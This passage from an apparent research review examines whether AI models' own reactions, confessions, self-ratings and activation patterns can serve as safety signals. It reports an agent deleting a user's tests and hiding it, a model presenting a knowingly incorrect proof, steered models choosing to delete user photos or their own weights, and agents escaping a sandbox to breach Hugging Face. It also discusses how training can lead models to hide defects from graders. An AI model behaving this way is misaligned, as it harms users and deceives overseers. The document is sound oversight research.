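Gondil measured the predictions with $d'$, the index of sensitivity that Kou and colleagues used for "Wait", with the hit rate in place of the detection rate. A second quantity, the criterion $c$, combines the same two rates to show which way the predictions lean:

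$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal. If $d'$ is 0, the model predicts its refusals no better than chance. The model leans towards predicting refusals if $c$ is negative and towards predicting answers if $c$ is positive.

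| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d'$ | 3.51 | 3.25 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| $c$ | −0.42 | +0.33 | +0.18 | −0.86 |
| Correct predictions, all requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Correct, requests refused 20–40% of the time | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Correct, requests refused 60–80% of the time | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |

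The two indices together imply that GPT-5.2 predicted about 85% of its refusals and wrongly predicted refusal for about 8% of the requests it answered. Llama's $d'$ was slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5's, but Llama was so biased towards predicting refusal that, on requests it almost always answered, nearly a third of its predictions were wrong.

All four models were worse at predicting whether they would refuse when the request was one they refused only some of the time. GPT-5.2's $d'$ fell from 1.78 on requests it almost always answered to 0.51 on those it refused 20% to 40% of the time. Each request had three wordings with one reply to each, so the requests in that group are essentially those refused once in three replies. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right about 67% of the time on these requests, and GPT-5.2 did no better than that. The two Claude models did somewhat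 better.

The three wordings also weaken one of Gondil's conclusions. Almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, which Gondil takes as a sign that refusal has fairly sharp boundaries. But three replies can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the design almost rules out a rate in that range.

High overall sensitivity does not mean the models have privileged access to their own limits. Among requests that a model nearly always answered or nearly always refused, $d'$ was 1.5 to 2.8, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 overall. Part of the overall sensitivity must therefore come from telling plainly harmful requests from plainly harmless ones, which most readers could do. Gondil did not test whether another model could predict the refusals equally well.

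The models' predictions of whether they would refuse were least accurate for requests that Gondil had classed as likely harmful, which the models refused 57% of the time. Sonnet 4's predictions were wrong for 20.7% of these requests, compared with 9.0% of borderline requests, which the models almost always answered. In 60 of its 63 errors, Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal but did not refuse. If a model answers a request that it separately predicted it would refuse, an overseer could review that answer.

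Measured accuracy depends on what counts as a refusal, because Claude and GPT models often decline one part of a request and help with another. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed.

The models' confidence in their predictions was useful for Sonnet 4.5 but misleading for GPT-5.2 and Llama. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence to 85.4% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. About two-thirds of its errors must therefore have been among the other 14.6%, so a company could catch most of the wrong predictions by having a person review only those cases. But GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence to 80% of its wrong predictions, and only 76.3% of Llama's most confident predictions were correct.

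### Recovering from unsafe reasoning

A model that would refuse a request put plainly may still begin to comply when an attacker disguises it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, trained reasoning models to recover after they had started down such a path. The training uses a separate guard model, which labels the reasoning as safe or unsafe at every token:

1. The model reasons about a request while the guard labels each token.
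2. If two consecutive labels are "unsafe", the software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores the part up to that point.
3. In a later round, the model has to continue from this stored beginning.
4. It earns a reward of 1 if it gives a safe answer to a harmful request, or a safe answer that is not a refusal to a harmless one. Otherwise it earns 0.

The stored text is close to on-policy, because it comes from the model's own recent failures and the software discards the oldest examples as new ones arrive. Zhang and colleagues compared this with four other methods: SafeChain and STAR-1, which both have the model imitate examples of safe reasoning; ordinary reinforcement learning with an algorithm called DAPO; and RECAP, which uses reinforcement learning from a fixed set of unsafe beginnings. WildJailbreak tests whether a model resists disguised harmful requests, and XSTest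 measures whether it still answers harmless requests that may look dangerous. Higher is better on both:

| | WildJailbreak, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | XSTest, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | WildJailbreak, Qwen3-8B | XSTest, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 48.1 | 91.2 | 56.0 | 98.8 |
| SafeChain | 59.6 | 99.6 | 66.8 | 100.0 |
| STAR-1 | 75.0 | 73.6 | 75.0 | 87.6 |
| DAPO | 70.5 | 95.2 | 82.8 | 98.5 |
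| RECAP | 74.9 | 94.0 | 80.2 | 96.2 |
| Self-ReSET | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.1 | 96.4 |

STAR-1 made both models safer but also led them to refuse many more harmless requests. With SafeChain, they answered nearly every harmless request but resisted fewer disguised attacks than with any other training method. Self-ReSET gave the strongest protection. The share of harmless requests left unanswered rose from 1.2% to 3.6% in Qwen3-8B and fell in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and neither model got worse at competition mathematics.

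The gains shrank when the harm was harder to see. In one test, attackers gradually worked a harmful purpose into reasoning that looked benign. Without added training, two DeepSeek-distilled models never recovered. After Self-ReSET, they scored 23.5 and 37 out of 100, compared with 3.0 and 10.5 for the best of the other methods, but they still failed in most cases.

It is unclear how much the models were reacting to their own text. A model that starts to comply and then stops may have detected a problem in its reasoning, or it may have reassessed the request itself. The counterfactual test could distinguish these explanations by keeping the request and replacing the unsafe reasoning with harmless reasoning of the same length. If the model switched to a safe response just as often, the unsafe reasoning would not be the cause.

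Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the models gave a safe final answer after the guard had labelled their reasoning unsafe, and Self-ReSET raised this rate substantially. The measure leaves out any unsafe reasoning that the guard missed.

In Nelson and Narens's terms, Self-ReSET trains control more directly than monitoring. The reward depends only on the final answer, so training doesn't specifically reward the model for reporting that it went wrong, and a user who sees a safe refusal may never learn that an attack nearly succeeded. To learn this, an overseer could run the guard model during ordinary use and record its warnings, whether or not the main model reacts.

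Training a model to use a special token when it reflects could make its reactions easier to count. Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained models to use such a token during generation and then recover from harmful output. Their measure of harm fell from 13.8% to 4.1%, and they also report gains in helpfulness. The models became more resistant to several attacks that the training had not targeted, including one designed against this defence. Software could log every use of the token, but the token's value as an alarm would depend on how often it followed harmless text.

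### Confessing afterwards

Once an agent has deleted a user's tests, changing course can't prevent the deletion, but admitting it could still help the user restore them. Ordinary training may discourage that admission. If one grader scores both the work and what the agent writes about it, the agent can score higher by concealing the deletion than by disclosing it.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) try to remove that incentive by asking the model for a separate report after it has answered. They reward the report only for honesty, and its score does not affect the reward for the answer. An agent that gained a high reward by deleting the tests could therefore admit it and keep that reward. GPT-5 Thinking, trained this way, often confessed to failings that its answer had left out, although the training made its confessions only modestly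 more honest.

The method depends on a grader that can recognise an honest report. If the grader has no information about the deleted tests, a report that omits them may receive as high a reward as one that mentions them. Separating the rewards also doesn't teach the model anything new about right and wrong. A model that judges the deletion legitimate can sincerely report that it followed its instructions. Self-attribution bias could make that judgement more likely, because the request for a confession comes after the model's own work.

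An overseer could reduce this problem by asking about actions as well as violations, for example "Did you delete or change any tests?" The model can answer without deciding whether doing so was wrong, and someone can check the answer against the files. But the overseer has to think of the question in advance.

### Answer thrashing

Training can also reward a model for an answer that the model can work out is wrong. Anthropic describes an example in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's report on the model's capabilities and risks. During training, the model worked on a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24. It derived 24 several times but kept writing 48.

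The model reacted each time. It remarked "I keep writing 48 by accident", apologised, wrote "I JUST TYPED 48 AGAIN" and suggested that a demon had possessed it. It then derived 24 once more and gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing". It resembles ChatGPT's repeated failures to produce a seahorse emoji.

This happened because the software that assigned rewards had 48 wrongly recorded as the correct answer, so training had rewarded the model for writing it. Anthropic traced the number to a feature (a recognisable pattern in the activations) that promoted "48" and was already active while the model processed the question. A tool that translates activations into words described the problem as one whose "standard answer is 48". The model had apparently memorised the rewarded answer, which then conflicted with its reasoning.

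This is a particularly clear case of monitoring without control, since the model correctly identified the answer as wrong but could not stop giving it. Its denial was partly right, because 48 didn't come from the reasoning it had just written, although nobody had inserted the number into its turn the way Lindsey had inserted "bread".

Anthropic revised this explanation in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Some thrashing involved variable names in code, so memorised sequences in general can cause it, not only wrongly labelled answers. The company estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts and was about 70% less frequent during Mythos Preview's training than during Opus 4.6's. The model usually recovers, though it sometimes gives up and returns an empty answer. Anthropic does not expect the behaviour to occur at an appreciable rate outside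 training.

The reaction in the geometry problem pointed to a real defect in the label. An overseer who treated the outburst as a sign of faulty reasoning would have looked in the wrong place. Anthropic reports that it has sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and fix badly framed training tasks.

### Emotion-like activity during failure

The thrashing transcript sounds distressed, and researchers have looked for matching patterns in the activations. They give these patterns labels such as "panic" or "desperate" based on the accompanying text. The labels do not establish whether a model experiences anything.

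Anthropic found that a feature associated with panic and anxiety was active in Opus 4.6 during answer thrashing. The feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. The company estimates that it appeared in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, far more often than thrashing did, so if it were used to detect thrashing, most detections would be false positives. A feature related to frustration was active in some thrashing episodes, and also when the model was stuck on an integral and every approach led back to the starting point.

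Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's activations over 40 examples of thrashing. Patterns labelled "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong word, stayed high while it struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. "Calm" and "content" moved the opposite way. The timing suggests an internal reaction to the wrong word. But without a comparison with errors that did not lead to thrashing, the result doesn't show how well these patterns would detect mistakes in general.

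Negative patterns sometimes also rose before misconduct. In one transcript, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview an inequality that it could not prove as stated. The "desperate" pattern rose as the model's attempts failed, then fell when the model settled on the trivial case where the free variables are zero. It rose again briefly when the model expressed doubt that this would work. Near the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" patterns rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

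An alarm based on "desperate" would have given a useful early warning here, but it would have gone quiet just as the model committed to the shortcut. A low reading after a high one could mean that the model had solved the problem or had stopped trying to, and the overseer would need to check the proof to find out which.

The second transcript involved a tool that returned no output. Mythos Preview made 847 increasingly exotic attempts to get round the fault. A pattern labelled "frustrated" peaked early, one labelled "desperate" built up gradually, and the model added comments to its code such as "# This is getting desperate". A user who could read the code would have had a warning in plain words. Towards the end, a pattern labelled "sorry" rose as the model repeatedly redrafted its apology for not answering. Two transcripts can illustrate such a warning but are too few to establish how often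 it precedes misconduct or how often no misconduct follows.

### Asking for a rating

Most overseers can't measure activations, so they would have to ask the model about its state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested how well a model's numerical ratings of its own state follow internal measurements in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*. They recorded 40 ten-turn conversations with Llama-3.2-3B about everyday topics such as meal planning. After each turn, in a separate copy of the conversation, they asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. They compared each rating with a probe reading from the model's last reply before the question.

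When the model simply wrote its most probable digit, the answers were nearly useless. At a given turn, it used on average only 1.1 to 3.9 different values across the 40 conversations, depending on the state. Martorell and Bianchi therefore used the probabilities behind the digit to calculate an expected rating:

$$E[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i \cdot P(i)$$

Suppose the model gives 7 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2. It writes "7", but the expected rating is 7.2. If the probabilities shift to 0.6 and 0.4, it still writes "7", but the expected rating rises to 7.4.

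The expected ratings correlated moderately with the probe readings. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put all cases in the same order, was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. The best-fitting rising curve explained 54% of the variation in ratings for interest, but only 12% for focus. Random directions in the activations matched the ratings much less closely. When the experimenters pushed the activations towards one end of a scale, the ratings moved the same way, so the link was at least partly causal.

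The larger Llama-3.1-8B did better on only some scales. Its correlations for wellbeing and interest rose to 0.93 and 0.96, but the correlation for impulsivity was close to zero. For focus it was −0.23, so the model tended to rate itself as less focused when the probe reading was higher. Martorell and Bianchi had developed their probes on the 3B model, so poor probes for the 8B model may explain some of this, but either way a strong correlation on one scale does not guarantee one on another.

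*Don't Ask*, by the same researchers, reports less favourable results, which suggests that the high correlations for wellbeing and interest may depend on the model and method. Customers of many commercial models also can't see the digit probabilities, only the answer itself, which is nearly always "7".

None of these conversations involved misconduct, so a rating that differs between dull and interesting conversations may not differ between honest work and a shortcut.

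### When the state changes the choice

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) provides evidence that emotion-like activity can change what a model does as well as accompany misconduct, so an overseer may not be able to treat it simply as a gauge. The experimenters wrote sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and comparison sentences about fear, anger, bodily sensations and neutral events. In each of 25 open models, they subtracted the average activations for the comparison sentences from the average for the painful ones, then removed variation that was common among the comparison sentences. They call the resulting direction the pain axis.

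They then pushed the activations of a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B along this direction and had it choose between two buttons. The fine-tuning was meant to stop the model from automatically denying that it had inner states. The table gives the share of first choices that went to the first option in each row. The "random" column shows the effect of pushing the activations equally far in random directions:

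| | No push | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Send a false answer, or send an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

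The model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with the push and 137 without it, and it continued to choose accurate answers over false ones, so a general breakdown alone does not explain the harmful choices. Pushes in random directions also led to some harmful choices, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. On four of the comparisons, at most 5 of 100 further random directions matched the effect of the pain axis. For buttons that offered pain relief as well as causing harm, 22 of the 100 matched or exceeded it.

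The push seems to have drawn the model's answers towards the harmful option, whatever the question. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked which of two buttons would be better to press and which would be worse, the model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts, so it did not show a clear preference for harm. The results also do not support the explanation that the model was trying to escape an unpleasant state. It chose the deletion without any promise of relief. When one button offered relief with no downside and the other did nothing, it pressed the relief button 56% of the time with the push and 86% without it.

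It is uncertain whether such activity ever becomes strong enough in ordinary use to have that effect. The results came from a narrow range of strengths. At half the strength, the model mostly chose as it did without a push, and at one and a half times, its choices depended on the position of the buttons. The researchers also tested the model, without altering its activations, in 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated it. Such conversations activated the pain axis, but the model made no harmful choice in 560 opportunities. However, the harmful option was extreme, so milder misconduct might still have become more common.

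The pain axis would also be a poor detector of harm to other people. Across the 25 models, it responded when someone mistreated the model, but its activation was lower when a user described their own suffering than in neutral conversations. The axis may therefore respond only weakly when an agent harms a user. If it is useful to an overseer at all, it is more likely to indicate that the model's next choices need checking than that its last one did damage.

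## Whether the reaction can serve as a safety signal

Suppose a company lets an AI agent run commands on its systems, and wants to use the agent's own reactions to decide which commands a person should check. The case for doing this rests on five premises:

1. The agent reacts more often after defective outputs than after sound ones.
2. The reactions come in time for someone to act on them.
3. They add something that a check from outside lacks.
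4. They occur for the defects that matter most.
5. They survive further training.

A reaction that is informative and early can save work even if another check would work just as well. But a company that treats no reaction as approval needs all five premises to hold, because it will let through every harmful command that doesn't draw a reaction.

### What an alarm and a silence are worth

Several experiments support the first premise for small mistakes. For example, OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning wrote "Wait" about three times as often after a planted arithmetic error as after correct steps. There are few comparable rates for misconduct, so the figures that follow are invented.

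An agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. It reacts to 35% of the harmful actions and to 5% of the harmless ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |

Only 7 of the 56 alarms (12.5%) are right. They are still worth checking, because 56 actions picked at random would include about one harmful action on average. The company learns much less when there is no alarm, which lowers the chance that an action is harmful from 2% to about 1.4% (13 in 944).

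The odds show where the difference comes from. Before any reaction, the odds that an action is harmful are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alarm multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and a silence multiplies them by the ratio of the two remaining shares:

$$\frac{1}{49} \times \frac{0.35}{0.05} = \frac{1}{7}, \qquad \frac{1}{49} \times \frac{0.65}{0.95} \approx \frac{1}{72}$$

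So an alarm makes the odds seven times higher, while a silence only reduces them by about a third. Changing the two rates gives these results:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Harmful actions among the silent ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | 7 | 49 | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| 35% | 1% | 7 | about 10 | about 42% | 1.3% |
| 35% | 0% | 7 | 0 | 100% | 1.3% |
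| 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0.2% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% makes an alarm more than three times as likely to be correct, but it leaves the value of silence almost unchanged because the same 13 actions are still missed. Only a higher detection rate makes silence reassuring. A company should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to check, but should not use silence as a reason to skip checks it would otherwise make.

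False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If an agent takes 50 harmless actions, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a rule that stops the agent at its first alarm would interrupt the task with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. At 1% per action, the probability is 39%.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

If the software runs each command before the model can react to it, a reaction helps only when the damage can be reversed or when the harm takes several more steps.

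Two recent incidents at OpenAI give some idea of the delays involved. In July 2026, agents that the company was testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In September, a model in training exploited a network fault to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

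These alarms came from outside monitors, not from the agents' own reactions, and the replay tested the system on an incident its designers already knew about. But a reaction would still need the same chain of people to act on it. An 18-minute delay is short for a 30-hour attack, but far too long to stop an agent from deleting a folder in one second.

The objection that "detection is not prevention" is therefore strongest for single, irreversible actions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports this objection to interpreting activations and monitoring models' written reasoning, two methods companies rely on. The objection is weaker for long tasks, because a reaction to step 5 that comes only at step 10 can still prevent step 40. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) observes that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities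 for unwanted actions. After pausing internal access to one such model, the company added monitoring of the whole sequence of actions.

An alarm also has to reach someone who knows how to respond, so an agent that writes "I should not have done that" in a log does not help if nobody reads it. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's teams are expected, by default, to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule applies to likely violations of critical security boundaries, after automated investigators have examined the alert. A company that applied it directly to the 56 alarms in the invented example would have to establish within 30 minutes that each of the 49 false alarms was false, or pause harmless work.

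The same system is faster than anything the model might write about itself. Its classifiers inspect the activations at every token the model samples, so they can flag a possible problem before the model has finished a command. Help Net Security reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the computation being monitored.

### Reading the model from outside

The third premise is disputed mainly because an overseer may not need a model's own account of its activations if software can read them directly.

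There is a serious case for using introspection in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. People who learn to recognise anger early can choose how to respond to it. Similarly, a developer could instruct an agent to stop and consult the user when it detects a state like desperation in itself. With that instruction, the model that made 847 attempts to get round a broken tool might have stopped after ten. Introspection might also use distinctions the model has learned that its developers have never thought to look for.

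The reply is that self-reports matter so much in people because nobody can read another person's brain in the detail with which developers can record a language model's activations. Developers can measure the pattern labelled "desperate", have software pause the agent when its activity rises, and pass the reading back to the agent. A self-report, by contrast, is shaped by what training has taught the model to say, so it may omit, distort or invent information.

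A developer can also train a copy of the model to answer questions about activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses such a copy, called an activation oracle. The researchers use software to extract an activation from the original model and feed it into the oracle's first layer, then ask the oracle whether the original model believes it is being evaluated or is in real use. Since the oracle starts with the same learned features as the original and is then trained for this one task, it should interpret the original's state at least as well as the original does.

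That argument assumes the oracle receives enough of the model's state. In this study it gets an activation from one of three depths in the network, whereas the original model can draw on what it has stored about the whole conversation. The oracle's answers can also be biased, so the researchers put "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders and average the results to allow for a tendency to favour the most recent option. An outside decoder's false-alarm and detection rates therefore need to be measured, just as a self-report's do.

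*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) compared the two routes directly. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, while they worked on ordinary test questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Each altered run had a matching sham run in which he asked the same question but changed nothing, so a model that always said yes would score no better than chance.

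None of the models' yes-or-no answers distinguished altered runs from sham runs better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007 across 11,216 pairs of runs. Yet a linear probe trained on the same activations separated the two with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. At deeper layers, up to the last one before the answer, the probe made no errors on the held-out cases. The information was therefore available to the model, but it did not affect the yes-or-no answer. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same verdict, but its stated confidence in that verdict weakly distinguished altered runs from sham runs, with an AUROC of 0.647.

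For an overseer with access to activations, this is strong evidence for using a probe before asking an untrained model of this size, but weaker evidence that outside decoding is better in general. Ferrara also tested a model trained to report this kind of change, and it correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, in directions it had not seen during training. Both the probe and the trained model had learned from examples in which an experimenter knew the truth, and developers have far fewer such examples of real misconduct. An altered activation is also not a harmful action, so these rates don't directly measure how models react to their own conduct.

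Models sometimes have an advantage in describing themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites research in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could, and research in which models needed less training data to explain themselves than to explain another model. But it also cites a study of judgements about language in which the advantage mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for how similar the models were. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) describes a recurring concern that outside observers can explain behaviour that looks like introspection.

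Singh and colleagues attribute a model's advantage in explaining its own activations to architecture. A model already works in its own internal representations, while a different model must first learn to translate them. If that is right, a decoder made from a copy of the model has the same advantage, and the overseer gains nothing by asking the original instead.

Customers of most commercial models can't read activations or train a decoder. Their alternative to using the model's own reaction is to have the text reviewed separately, and the cheapest way to do that is to give it to the same model in a new conversation.

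### Review in a fresh context

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 reviews its own work better in a new conversation. The model produced 30 pieces of work: Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each, such as a date function that counted Saturdays as business days. The model then reviewed every piece under four conditions.

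Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer reported, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Review | What the reviewer could read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
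| Same session | The whole history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The whole history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh review did better than a second review in the same session, with a p-value of 0.004 (a difference that large would be very unlikely if the two were equal). But its lead over a single review in the same session was only 1.5 points, and with a p-value of 0.26, chance could easily explain it. A company that wants a second look has some reason to start a new session for it, but these results do not establish that a new session beats asking once in the old one.

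An earlier version of the paper reported that the fresh review came first in all three runs of the experiment. It came first only in the first run, with an F1 of 37.2%, and scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the others. Song also excluded one run of the same-session review after finding that 92% of the reviewer's comments appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. With that run included, the fresh review would have beaten the single same-session review with a p-value of 0.043, so the earlier version's broader conclusion depended on those doubtful records.

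Language also complicates the remaining comparison. The work was in Korean, and the model reviewed it in Korean in the old session but in English in the new one. Using English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered the English reviews' scores, because the scoring software matched comments to Korean descriptions of the errors.

The gap is small, whereas the code monitor in Khullar and colleagues' study benefited greatly from a fresh context. One reason may be that Song planted the errors. The model had not chosen them, so any tendency to rate its own decisions leniently would have had less effect. A fresh reviewer might have a larger advantage on mistakes the model made itself, but Song did not test this.

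The overall scores are low in every condition. Even the best reviewer missed almost three-quarters of the planted errors, so a fresh review that finds nothing is weak evidence that the work is sound. More than two-thirds of that reviewer's comments matched none of the planted errors, but this is not a reliable false-alarm rate, because some of those comments may have identified other real mistakes.

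The third premise depends on whether the two reviewers found the same errors, and none of these figures measures that. The original conversation can contain useful facts that the finished work lacks. For example, if an agent reports that its tests pass when it never ran them, the transcript shows this but the final code does not. The original model could use this fact in its reaction, but so could a separate reviewer with the transcript.

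### Errors that the reviewer shares

Showing a model its own output in a new conversation removes the signs that the model wrote it, but leaves the weights unchanged. If the model has learned a false date, it will judge that date using the same weights that produced it.

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) shows how far training can overcome this. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer fine-tuned ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. A probe read the prediction from the activations. Before training, the models' verbally stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between prediction and accuracy was 0.73 on topics held out of the training set.

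This looks like self-knowledge, but in many cases the models had learned to estimate something else. Yax and colleagues measured how concentrated a model's probabilities were on one answer:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the options and $M$ is their number. Suppose a model gives 97% of its probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the three others. Its consistency is 0.88, although its chance of answering correctly is 1%.

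On medical topics held out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions where the model kept choosing the same wrong answer. On new arithmetic questions, which closely resembled the training questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy. But when models trained on arithmetic were given questions about medicine or general science, their predictions went back to following consistency.

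Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn where it tends to fail on familiar topics, much as an observer could, but that on other topics it has only its own confidence to go on. It may then be unable to detect its confident errors by introspection. Before answering, the models predicted whether they would fail, so the experiment did not test reactions to a finished answer. The probes of Tan and colleagues did find many repeated errors, perhaps because probes partly learn which topics a model gets wrong, but that knowledge would help much less on a new topic.

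The appendix to *Cross-Context Review* describes a blind spot that a fresh session did not remove. One session reviewed a draft of the paper and found 15 errors, including figures that disagreed with each other, but missed the errors in the references. A later session, asked to focus on the references, found that 7 of 15 entries had wrong or invented author details, including three with nonexistent co-authors. So a fresh session could find this kind of error, but only when asked to look for it.

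Some false claims got past that reviewer too. The published first version attributed to Tsui's study of the self-correction blind spot a rise from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks became harder, but those figures do not appear in Tsui's paper. Repeated rereading of the draft had not revealed the error. Song found and removed the figures after checking every citation against its source.

An invented calculation shows why adding more reviewers of the same kind helps less than it seems to. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If the misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss 4%. Now suppose that 10% of all errors come from a false belief that every copy of the model has, so every copy misses them. To give a total of 20%, each copy must miss about 11% of the remaining errors. Two copies will then both miss

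$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.11^2 \approx 0.11$$

or 11% of the total. No number of further copies can bring the figure below 10%.

The overseer needs evidence that does not depend on the model's beliefs. A program either runs or crashes, regardless of what the model expects. A search can establish whether a cited author exists, and a list of files can show whether the agent deleted any. But if a model misreads a request and then writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the misreading. An agent that can edit the tests can also make them pass without fixing anything, so the overseer needs to prevent it from editing them.

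Another model can help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the repeated errors of one Llama model and one Qwen model on factual questions. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so an overseer would have to measure the overlap again for the kind of defect they want to detect.

Deliberate misconduct is a further problem for the fourth premise. An agent may react to a careless deletion because the result conflicts with its plan, but a deliberate deletion is part of the plan, so there is no such conflict to detect.

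An average detection rate can conceal this. In the invented example, if 16 of the 20 harmful actions were accidents, 4 were deliberate, and all 7 true alarms followed accidents, the detection rate would still be 35%. But the share of deliberate harm would rise slightly, from 4 in all 1,000 actions to 4 in the 944 that raised no alarm, because the alarms would have removed only other actions. Silence would therefore be no evidence that the most serious defects were absent.

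### What training does to the signal

Suppose a developer trains a model to produce high-scoring outputs, and an output loses points whenever it includes "I may have made a mistake". The model can raise its score by making fewer mistakes or by leaving out the sentence, and leaving out the sentence is usually easier to learn. Both reduce the number of warnings, so an overseer who looks only at that number cannot tell which happened.

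Rewarding alarms has the opposite problem. Suppose the model gains 1 point for an alarm after a defective output and loses $b$ points for an alarm after a sound one. If the chance of a defect is $p$, an alarm pays on average whenever

$$p > b(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{b}{1+b}$$

With no penalty for false alarms, the model does best by raising an alarm every time, so its alarms don't distinguish defective outputs from sound ones. With a penalty of $b = 1$, it does best to stay silent unless a defect is more likely than not, so it would not warn about a 12.5% chance of harm. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the threshold to about 9%. The developer can therefore adjust how readily the model reacts, but only to defects that the grader can recognise. If the model successfully hides a defect, the grader counts its silence as correct. Confession training has the same limit.

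Instead of rewarding alarms, researchers can reward accurate self-judgement. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had models attach a confidence score to each sentence they wrote. The main aim was "faithful" confidence, which means that the score should match how consistently the model makes the same claim when sampled again. The models also had to predict what share of their scores would be faithful. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is that prediction and $F_{\text{gold}}$ is the measured share, the quality of the self-judgement is

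$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

When a response was more faithful than its group's average, the software multiplied that part of its training signal by $1 + Z$. A model that predicted 0.8 and achieved 0.8 would get a factor of 2, while one that predicted 0.3 and achieved 0.8 would get 1.75. Only above-average responses received this bonus, so a model could not gain it by accurately predicting its own failure.

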